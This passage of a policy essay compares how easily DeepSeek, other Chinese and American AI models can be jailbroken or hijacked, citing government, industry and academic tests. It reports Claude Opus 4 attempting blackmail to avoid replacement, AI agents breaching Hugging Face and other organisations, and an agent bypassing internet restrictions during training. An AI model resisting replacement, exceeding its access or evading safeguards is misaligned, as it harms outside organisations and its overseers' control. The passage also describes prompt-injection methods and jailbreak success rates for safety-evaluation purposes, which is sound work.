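Clark introduced his claim about managing risk by describing a test of an American model. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In some versions of the test, Claude tried to blackmail him. Clark told Congress that models from every major laboratory behaved in similar ways, then said that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China."

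A year later, American companies' agents broke into outside systems. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity test, had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

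These were accidents of the kind Clark had warned about, but they happened outside the laboratory. The companies were also slow to notice. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Anthropic's misconfigured tests dated back to April.

A defender of Clark's view can reply that a company can manage a risk without preventing every accident. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the public what had happened, and outsiders investigated OpenAI's case. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Such disclosure lets governments, customers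 and competitors respond, and DeepSeek's record gives little reason to expect that company to do the same.

The reply is strong, but the pauses did not end the problem. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work with its most capable models. The companies also paused voluntarily, whereas Amodei's argument had relied on a law that would bind all of them.

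Clark's contrast also depends on American developers knowing how to control the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disputed this in July, writing that leading AI scientists in both Silicon Valley and Shanghai do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. American companies have shown that they can admit failures and pause work. A direct comparison would require a similar accident at a Chinese company, and outsiders might never learn of one.

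## The case that the problem is general, and the case that the tests show little

Two other readings of the R1 tests put less weight on DeepSeek being a Chinese company. In the first, R1 is an early sign of a general problem with frontier AI, because capable models spread within months and any developer may release one without working safeguards. In the second, the tests showed little. The strongest argument for this second reading is that R1 knew too little to be dangerous, which was largely right in early 2025 but is less convincing for the open-weight models that followed.

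### A problem of frontier AI in general

Four months after R1's release, Steven Adler, who had led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, argued in detail that the problem is general. In *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (2025), he took R1 as evidence of how quickly one developer can match another. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

Adler thought DeepSeek had created little specific risk by matching o1, because it had reproduced general reasoning skills. He was more worried about what developers would reproduce next. A week before his article, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic training make biological weapons. Adler saw no secret technique behind Opus 4 and expected other developers to match it with enough data and chips. No American law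 required them to take Anthropic's precautions.

This argument does not require all models to be equally weak. Claude and o1-preview blocked most of Cisco's attacks, so a developer can do much better than DeepSeek did. But the danger depends on the least careful developer among those able to build a dangerous model. Suppose, as an invented example, that eight developers can build one and that each has an independent 20% chance of releasing it without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is

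1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

Stopping one of the eight lowers the chance only to 79%. A law that fully restrains five of them lowers it to 49%. Real developers influence one another and nobody knows the true probabilities, but the example shows why action against a single company achieves little and why national laws help but are not enough.

Adler called this "the adoption problem". He wanted the United States to require safety testing by law, with objective criteria for which models are covered, such as the computing power used in training, and perhaps a minimum testing period. Internationally, he wanted "mutual containment" instead of a race. He argued that an American company reaching a dangerous capability first does not stop a Chinese company from reaching it soon afterwards.

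Adler agreed with Amodei that jurisdiction matters. He listed three features that made DeepSeek a worrying example: anyone can download its models, nobody can enforce safeguards on them, and the company is outside US jurisdiction. The first two are also true of an American open-weight model. He added that China faces the same problem, since it cannot control what American companies release.

Amodei and Adler disagree mainly about whether rival governments can make a lasting agreement. Amodei expected little from treaties, while Adler pointed to past bans on chemical weapons. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because model weights are easier to copy and hide than chemical stockpiles.

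Some of the people who tested R1 also drew general conclusions at the time. Murphy and colleagues at FAR.AI reported in February 2025 that they could strip the safeguards from American closed models as well as from R1. Yaron Singer, Hamed Hassani and their colleagues wrote in the Cisco post that their work showed an urgent need for rigorous security evaluation in AI development. The post also contrasted R1 with other leading models, so readers could find support in it for seeing the problem as general or as particular to R1.

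### The testers' commercial interests

Critics of the tests pointed out that the testers had something to gain. One commenter on the post accused Cisco of pandering to big companies and undermining a disruptor. Another wrote that all language models had these weaknesses and that only DeepSeek-R1's national origin was new.

Cisco's and Anthropic's interests would bias their results in different ways. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it gains if every model looks weak. That gives it a reason to choose a powerful attack, which raises all the scores, but no obvious reason to go easier on Llama or GPT-4o than on R1. Its comparison between models is therefore less suspect than its headline figure of 100%. Cisco also had a reason to put R1 in the headline, since DeepSeek had dominated the news that week. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it gains from a wide gap between the two companies'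 models. Its comparison between them is therefore the result that most needs checking.

A result can be true even if the tester has an interest in it, but replication is then important, ideally by people with other interests. DeepSeek had an interest in reporting a good result for R1, yet its own test found that the bare model gave unsafe replies to most jailbreaks. The academics in Spain, who had no rival product, also found a DeepSeek model less safe than OpenAI's, although they tested a distilled version and OpenAI's model had a filter. Together these results make it very likely that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but they do not confirm the exact figures from Cisco or Anthropic, which outsiders cannot reproduce.

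### Chinese reactions to Amodei's claim

Amodei's remark that DeepSeek's model had no blocks against producing information about biological weapons soon reached Chinese readers. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* collected reactions from the social media platforms WeChat and Weibo in February 2025. Some accounts had translated the whole interview, including his criticism of China's political system, but one translation later disappeared from WeChat.

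One WeChat account agreed that AI safety was important but warned against people who use it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Another saw a double standard in Amodei supporting limits on chip sales to China and calling DeepSeek's model unsafe, then inviting Chinese researchers to work in the United States. An account about investment summarised his view as being that containing China matters more than AI safety, and said this shifted responsibility for AI's risks onto China. Other writers were pleased and took the interview as proof that China had become a serious competitor.

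ChinaTalk chose these posts, so they do not show what Chinese readers in general thought. The suspicion behind them is reasonable, since Amodei argued for export controls in the same interview and a warning about DeepSeek helped his case. But as the investment account reported, Amodei also gave a safety reason for wanting a larger American lead, which was that the United States would have more time to refine and regulate its technology.

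His motives are also irrelevant to whether the model answered the questions. None of the posts ChinaTalk quotes disputes that it did or cites a competing test. Critics could have used Cisco's figures to make a better charge of double standards, by asking why American officials and executives worried so much about R1 and so little about Llama.

### Refusal as censorship

Some people thought a low refusal rate was good. One commenter told Cisco it was running a "self-censorship benchmark" and boasting about it. Others thought R1 was better because it answered more, or suggested developers might prefer to build on a model with fewer restrictions. A Weibo user quoted by ChinaTalk wrote that many people were already annoyed by how much Claude blocked.

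The argument has some force. Refusals hinder legitimate users, and they stop few criminals if the same information is in a library. An attack success rate doesn't measure how much a model hinders legitimate users, so a model that refused every request, harmful or not, would score a perfect 0%. To judge whether a developer has struck a sensible balance, testers also need to know how often its model refuses harmless requests, and Cisco's 50 requests were all harmful.

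The objection is weaker for more serious requests. Refusing to help plan an attack with a pathogen may protect far more people than refusing to write a cruel joke. Safeguards against requests about weapons exist to protect people other than the user, so they matter even if R1 posed no risk to its users, as one commenter wrote.

People who dislike censorship also had reasons to dislike DeepSeek. Victor Shih, a China specialist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote for ChinaTalk that the chatbot answered his first three questions about Chinese generals but refused from the fourth onwards. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. The model praised the government's response and gave no number. R1 was permissive about some kinds of harm but restrictive about politics, so its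 low refusal rate on HarmBench is not evidence that it allowed free expression.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A more technical objection is that users can remove any safeguard from an open-weight model. One of Cisco's commenters wrote that such a model "has no jail to break" and that limits on its use belong in the licence. But R1's MIT licence does not forbid harmful uses, and criminals would ignore a licence that did.

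The point about removal is sound, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, accepts most of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers.

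A perfect score for R1 or Llama would therefore have given false reassurance about skilled attackers. But most users never retrain a model. They use an app, or a product that another company has built on the model. That company gets the model's default behaviour unless it adds its own filters, which one of Cisco's commenters described as simple. Default refusals can also deter casual users who would not bother to look for a way around them. The tests of R1 are informative about these users and much less so about determined ones.

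If safeguards on open weights do not last, the developer's main control is the decision to publish the weights, and the model's abilities matter more than its refusals. This problem has also led to a wider dispute about whether anyone should publish the most capable models. AISI recognises that openness has benefits, such as keeping data private, adapting a model to a specific task and doing safety research that needs the weights.

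Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, goes further. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, and his company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend against OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this overstates the benefit, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week as ransomware gangs can. He says the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. The Next Web also reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks does not so far seem to cover open models. If so, it would miss American open-weight models as well as DeepSeek's.

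### Low capability and the lag of open-weight models

The strongest objection to the alarm about R1 is that the model was not capable enough to be dangerous. Even a model that answers every question gives an attacker little help if the answers are bad. Anthropic's own tests support this objection, since R1 scored far below Claude on pathogen evaluations and, according to Clark, posed no materially new risk.

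The usual reply is that this protection is temporary, because open-weight models follow the closed frontier by months. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives a newer Epoch AI figure for a later Chinese model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used a different index of general capability and measured the gap in days. He counted back from the date each model's weights became public to the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

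| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | general | 130 days |
| Epoch AI | best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | general | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | best available, January to May 2026 | general | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
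| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | general | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | general | 175 days |

Epoch AI's average gap of four months depends on a fairly lenient definition of catching up. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. When they required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger still. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise them more for the public ones, and companies with closed models do not always release their best.

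AISI based its estimate on two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The other, longer tests simulate a whole attack on a network without active defenders. In one of these, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

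The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long test run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either Claude model. AISI had measured a wider gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

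Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with Western cybersecurity agencies that it was no longer possible to keep such powerful abilities out of the wrong hands. That may be right in the long run, but it undervalues the delay, which AISI treats as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

Epoch AI's data also provide a partial check of Adler's prediction. Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted his article, scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. An open-weight Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025, two months after Opus 4, scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap widely, so the two models may be about equal. A freely downloadable model therefore seems to have caught up with Opus 4 in general ability even faster than Adler's comparison with R1 suggested. None of the estimates in the table shows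 whether the Qwen model also matched Opus 4 in knowledge of biological weapons, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

The newest estimates partly support both the view that the problem is general and the view that stresses China. The leading American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was less than six months behind closed models, so Chinese companies are not alone in releasing capable weights. But the Chinese leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months ahead of Ergo. If that lead persists, the most capable model that anyone can download will usually be Chinese.

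### What novices could do with the models of mid-2025

Test scores don't show whether a model helps anyone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

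Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. R1 was less capable than the Claude 4 models, so it would probably have helped these participants even less. That supports the view that R1 did not make ordinary people dangerous in early 2025.

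The trial does not rule out that the models helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore plausible and a very large one unlikely. Participants with the models did better at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, although both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

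The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, which might prefer a reassuring result. But the team registered its main measure of success in advance, and the people who judged the participants' work did not know who had used AI, so a funder's preference could have had little effect on the outcome.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They studied novices, who may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and gave them only four hours of training in how to use the models. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

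A later analysis suggests that the result may not hold for newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined transcripts from the trial. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only thing holding them back. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If better advice leads to better laboratory work, the lag estimates suggest that freely downloadable models could offer similar help within months of the closed ones.

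## Whether DeepSeek's models are easier to misuse than American ones

DeepSeek's 2025 models were much easier to misuse than the leading closed American models for anyone with a ready-made jailbreak. The US government reported this in September 2025, and DeepSeek's own figures for R1 are consistent with it. The gap between R1 and GPT-4o was far smaller when testers asked harmful questions plainly, and also smaller under Cisco's automated attack. Some American models have weak defences too. In a large public competition on agent hijacking, attackers had their highest success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

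### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI tested DeepSeek's original R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, the last of which came out in August 2025. It compared them with American models, namely OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST. NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably responded at least as often. TechRepublic reported that, in the same evaluation, the DeepSeek models gave detailed answers about phishing, malware and other restricted subjects in 95% to 100% of tests, while the American models complied in 5% to 12%. NIST's 94% is just below TechRepublic's range for DeepSeek, so the two accounts probably use different groups of requests or different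 ways of judging the answers. The gap between the DeepSeek and American models is more than 80 percentage points in both accounts.

The requests were openly malicious, so the test did not depend on how the models handle ambiguous questions, such as one about poisons that could come from a student or a murderer. The jailbreak was also common, so the result is a better guide than Cisco's to what an attacker with little skill could get from the models.

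The age of the models can't explain the gap. Anthropic released Opus 4 in the same month as R1-0528, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in the same month as V3.1.

Filters might explain part of the difference. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights rather than through the companies' services. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of the other three private. CAISI must have used an online service for those three, and a filter there may have stopped some requests before the model answered.

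Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the question being asked. A test of which model a criminal could use more easily should compare the models as people can get them, with DeepSeek's weights unfiltered and GPT-5 behind OpenAI's safeguards. Finding out which company trained its model better requires comparing both without filters.

Because the government had given CAISI a political task, its result needs confirmation from a tester with other interests, which DeepSeek itself provided.

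### The American open-weight model in the test

Of the four American models, gpt-oss is the most informative because anyone can download it, as they can R1. If it had complied as often as DeepSeek's models, the gap would be mainly between open and closed models. If it had resisted as well as GPT-5, openness could not explain why DeepSeek's models did so badly.

NIST's announcement combines the American results into one figure and does not name the models behind it. It compares DeepSeek's models with "frontier" American models on hijacking, but on jailbreaking it uses the broader term "reference" models, which could include gpt-oss.

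If the jailbreak test did include gpt-oss, the model must have done far better than DeepSeek's. TechRepublic's range would put its compliance at 12% or less. Even without that range, an average of 8% across four equally weighted models would limit gpt-oss to

4 × 8% = 32%

and it could have reached 32% only if the other three had refused every request.

The evidence therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a developer can release an open-weight model that resists common jailbreaks. Llama's 96% attack success rate in Cisco's test shows that an American company can also release one that fails against a stronger attack. Scores varied widely in Cisco's later test of eight open-weight models, which supports the same conclusion.

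### DeepSeek's comparison with other models

A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* includes a safety report that compares DeepSeek's models with four from other developers. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to questions from its own set of 1,120. GPT-4o then classified each reply as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek wrote that these labels matched human judgment for more than 95% of the replies it sampled from its tests on plain questions.

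| Model | Weights | Unsafe, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, model alone | open | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, model alone | open | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | open | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | closed | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
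| DeepSeek-R1, with filter | open | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with filter | open | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |

The result for R1 alone is close to CAISI's 94% for R1-0528, though the two tests used different requests and jailbreaks. The testers had opposite interests, so their agreement is good evidence that the weakness was real.

The table doesn't support a simple division between Chinese and American models. Qwen2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, gave about as many unsafe answers under jailbreaks as GPT-4o and fewer on plain questions. DeepSeek's V3 was 6 points worse than GPT-4o under jailbreaks, but R1 was almost 50 points worse than V3. DeepSeek built both models on the same base, so in early 2025 the great weakness was specific to R1. That had changed by August, since V3.1 was no more secure than R1-0528 in CAISI's evaluation.

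On plain questions, R1's rate of unsafe answers was only 3 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's. If the 1,120 questions were a random sample, two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 7% of the time. The other American models did much better, each giving unsafe answers to roughly 10% of the questions.

These comparisons favour the closed models, because DeepSeek tested other companies' models with their filters on and its own both with and without a filter. GPT-4o refused 57% of the jailbroken requests, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how many of those refusals came from the model itself. It is unclear whether Qwen2.5 was tested with a filter. DeepSeek wrote that all results for other companies included their filters, but later grouped Qwen with models that lack one when people run them locally.

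With its filter on, R1 gave fewer unsafe answers than any of the American models. But DeepSeek wrote both the filter and the test, and the filter's instructions include a specific warning about jailbreaks, so a new attack might get past it more easily. The filtered R1 also refused seven of every eight jailbroken requests. V3 with the same filter gave even fewer unsafe answers and refused only about half, so far more of its replies could be both safe and useful.

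DeepSeek wrote that R1 handled questions about illegal and criminal behaviour exceptionally well. By the company's own figures, this is true only of the filtered service, where 6.6% of answers on that subject were unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% were unsafe, the highest share of any model in the comparison.

DeepSeek also tested the models on six public sets of safety questions. On five of them, R1's scores average 96.1%, the same as GPT-4o's and within two points of every other model's. On the sixth, HarmBench, R1 by itself scored 35.0%, compared with 67.0% for V3 by itself, 72.7% for GPT-4o and 83% to 84% for Claude, o1 and Qwen2.5. A writer could therefore have used any of the other five sets to present R1 as an ordinary model.

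The company also translated its questions into 50 languages. A safe answer earned full marks, a refusal most of the marks, and an unsafe answer none. R1 alone scored 74.2%, against 75.2% for GPT-4o and 88.3% for Claude. R1 scored at least 60% in every language, while GPT-4o fell below 60% in two. On plain questions in many languages, R1 was about as safe as an American model that hundreds of companies were already using, and well behind the best one.

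### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's models had changed a good deal by 2026. CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the open-weight V4 Pro on 1 May, but it covers only capability and cost. Without jailbreaking or hijacking results, it can't show whether DeepSeek had improved on the 94%.

The capability results still matter for misuse, because a more capable model can give more help once it is jailbroken. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is more credible because it chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public. Even by that estimate, someone who jailbroke V4 Pro would get help from a model about as capable as the best American one of the previous summer.

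FAR.AI tested V4 Pro's safeguards that month with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). V4 Pro refused every direct request, but it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every subject when the testers used any of three jailbreaks.

The attacks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was also the most successful, at 100%. Somebody had already posted it on social media as a jailbreak for V4 Pro's predecessor, V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro unchanged. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the loss of accuracy that some jailbreaks cause gave little protection.

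V4 Pro refused every direct request, which looks like real progress. R1 had refused only 5.6% of DeepSeek's plain questions, although many of those were milder than FAR.AI's and a careful answer was often better than a refusal. V4 Pro now refuses a casual user who asks for help with a weapon, but someone who spends 15 minutes looking for a jailbreak can get almost everything they ask for. DeepSeek seems to have made little progress against jailbreaks since R1.

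The FAR.AI team used DeepSeek's official API. A year earlier, DeepSeek had reported that its filter kept R1's rate of unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%. Either the API did not have that filter in 2026, or these jailbreaks defeated it. Either way, the filtered figures in DeepSeek's paper are a poor guide to what a paying customer could get from V4 Pro.

FAR.AI included no American model, so its figures cannot show how much easier V4 Pro was to jailbreak than GPT-5.5 or Claude.

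### Other Chinese models in 2026

CAISI did include DeepSeek V4 in security tests two months later, as a comparison for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. For the jailbreak test, CAISI wrote 30 requests about offensive hacking, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best on each model. This is a harder test than using the same jailbreak on every model, because each model faces the one most effective against it.

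Even then, GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI had downloaded the weights and added no filter, so the resistance came from the model itself. A Chinese company had released an open-weight model that resisted public jailbreaks on a subject where DeepSeek's models had failed almost completely a year earlier. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but called the model's safeguards mixed overall.

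The verdict was mixed because of how GLM-5.2 handled requests that did not sound malicious. It refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to work as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

In these tests, CAISI ran closed American models with their filters on and Chinese models without filters. It said this matched how people would use each kind of model. It named no American open-weight model in the comparison. The tests show that users met less resistance on biology from GLM-5.2 than from Claude or GPT-5.5, but they can't separate the effect of having a Chinese developer from the effect of having no filter.

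A joint British and American test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 leaves the same question open. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability, so the test did not compare refusals.

Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models had succeeded in six and seven of ten, but the public can't use those models in the form the agencies tested. In practice, an attacker chooses between a weaker model that attempts every request and a stronger one that often refuses, and test scores alone do not show which would help more.

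### Agent hijacking

Agent hijacking harms the user, unlike a jailbreak, which helps a malicious user. In an earlier account of its methods, CAISI explained that it tests for hijacking by giving an agent a legitimate task and hiding a malicious one in the data the agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the malicious task.

In the September 2025 evaluation, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on frontier American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. TechRepublic reports that agents running on the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

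If the 12 is a ratio of average rates, the American models followed the planted instructions at most about 8% of the time, since DeepSeek's rate can't exceed 100%. We can't tell from the ratio whether DeepSeek's agents followed them almost always or only fairly often. R1's 37% suggests the latter, at least for that kind of theft. DeepSeek's models thus seem to have resisted hijacking better than jailbreaks, although CAISI found them far worse than the American models at resisting both.

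*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader comparison, analysing about 272,000 attacks by 464 people on 13 models in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action. In nearly every scenario, the agent also had to hide this from the user in its final reply. The organisers concealed the models' names so that attackers could not target a company they disliked.

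Attackers hijacked every model at least once. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 4.8% on Moonshot's Kimi K2. DeepSeek V3.1 had a lower rate than Gemini, but attackers succeeded at least once in every scenario they tried on either model, compared with 13 of 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5.

Gemini's rate in the competition was 17 times that of Opus 4.5, a larger ratio between two American models than CAISI had found between DeepSeek's model and the American ones. The two ratios come from different tests, but they show how much the measured gap between the countries depends on which American models are used. CAISI's reference models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were among the most resistant in the competition.

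If each attempt succeeded independently at the measured rate, an attacker would need about 8 attempts for an even chance of hijacking Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 for Kimi K2 and 138 for Opus 4.5. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios were much harder than others and attackers learn from their failures. The attackers in the test also had more information than a real criminal would, including the whole earlier conversation, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

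After the competition, the team took 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models, including two that had not competed.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Share of the saved attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | open | 53% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | United States | closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | China | open | 35% |
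| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | United States | closed | 2.5% |

The Kimi models were tested on 2,449 of the attacks because they cannot process images. The figures are much higher than in the competition because every attack had already worked on some model. They also overstate the differences between models somewhat, since most of the attacks came from the weaker models and some were retested on the same model they had first worked on. But an Amazon model did about as badly as Alibaba's, and both Kimi models did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

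Whether a model's weights are open predicts the results better than its nationality does, though not perfectly. Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight models as generally less robust, a group that includes Meta's SecAlign 70B as well as the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. A model's score on hard science questions did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on those questions, yet attackers succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. A model's family and the training its developer gave it seemed to matter more.

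The team also took the 44 saved attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that attacks that work on so many models may exploit a weakness in how models follow instructions. That would be a general problem with current language models, and one that some developers have reduced much further than others.

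In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model it tested, through emails, calendar entries and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. CAISI then used a program that kept devising new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because CAISI ran the harder test on only one malicious task.

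Newer results may already have changed the order. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further quarterly rounds of the competition, with newer models, up to August 2026.

### How the gap changes with the attack

R1 and GPT-4o are the only pair of models that faced three strengths of attack in the tests by DeepSeek and Cisco.

| Attack | Tester | R1 | GPT-4o | Gap |
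|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain questions) | DeepSeek | 25.2% | 22.0% | 3 points |
| Ready-made jailbreaks | DeepSeek | 85.9% | 30.4% | 56 points |
| Jailbreaks written by a program | Cisco | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

The last row comes from a different set of requests and a different judge, so only the broad pattern matters. Plain questions revealed little of R1's weakness, and Cisco's program defeated both models most of the time. The large difference appeared when an attacker only copied a known jailbreak. Although R1 and GPT-4o scored close together under Cisco's attack, R1 was easier for an unskilled person to jailbreak.

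CAISI's result of 94% against 8% fits the same pattern, since CAISI used a common jailbreak. The gap is wider there because GPT-5 and Opus 4 probably resisted better than GPT-4o, while DeepSeek's models had not improved. Nobody has published figures for Llama under DeepSeek's templates or CAISI's jailbreak, so it is unknown whether R1 was also much weaker than Llama, the American open-weight model that came closest to it in Cisco's test.

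DeepSeek's weaker safeguards could be improved. TechRepublic reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 into a version that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. GLM-5.2 is independent evidence that a Chinese developer can make an open-weight model resist public jailbreaks.

DeepSeek's models are much easier to misuse than the best American ones, but attacks on the American models sometimes work too. Some attempts to hijack Opus 4.5 succeeded, and the American reference models answered about one in twelve malicious requests under CAISI's jailbreak. An attacker needs more attempts and more knowledge to get help from these models. If the model is closed, the company can also notice repeated attempts and close the account, which it can't do when someone runs downloaded weights.

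## What made R1 comply with harmful requests

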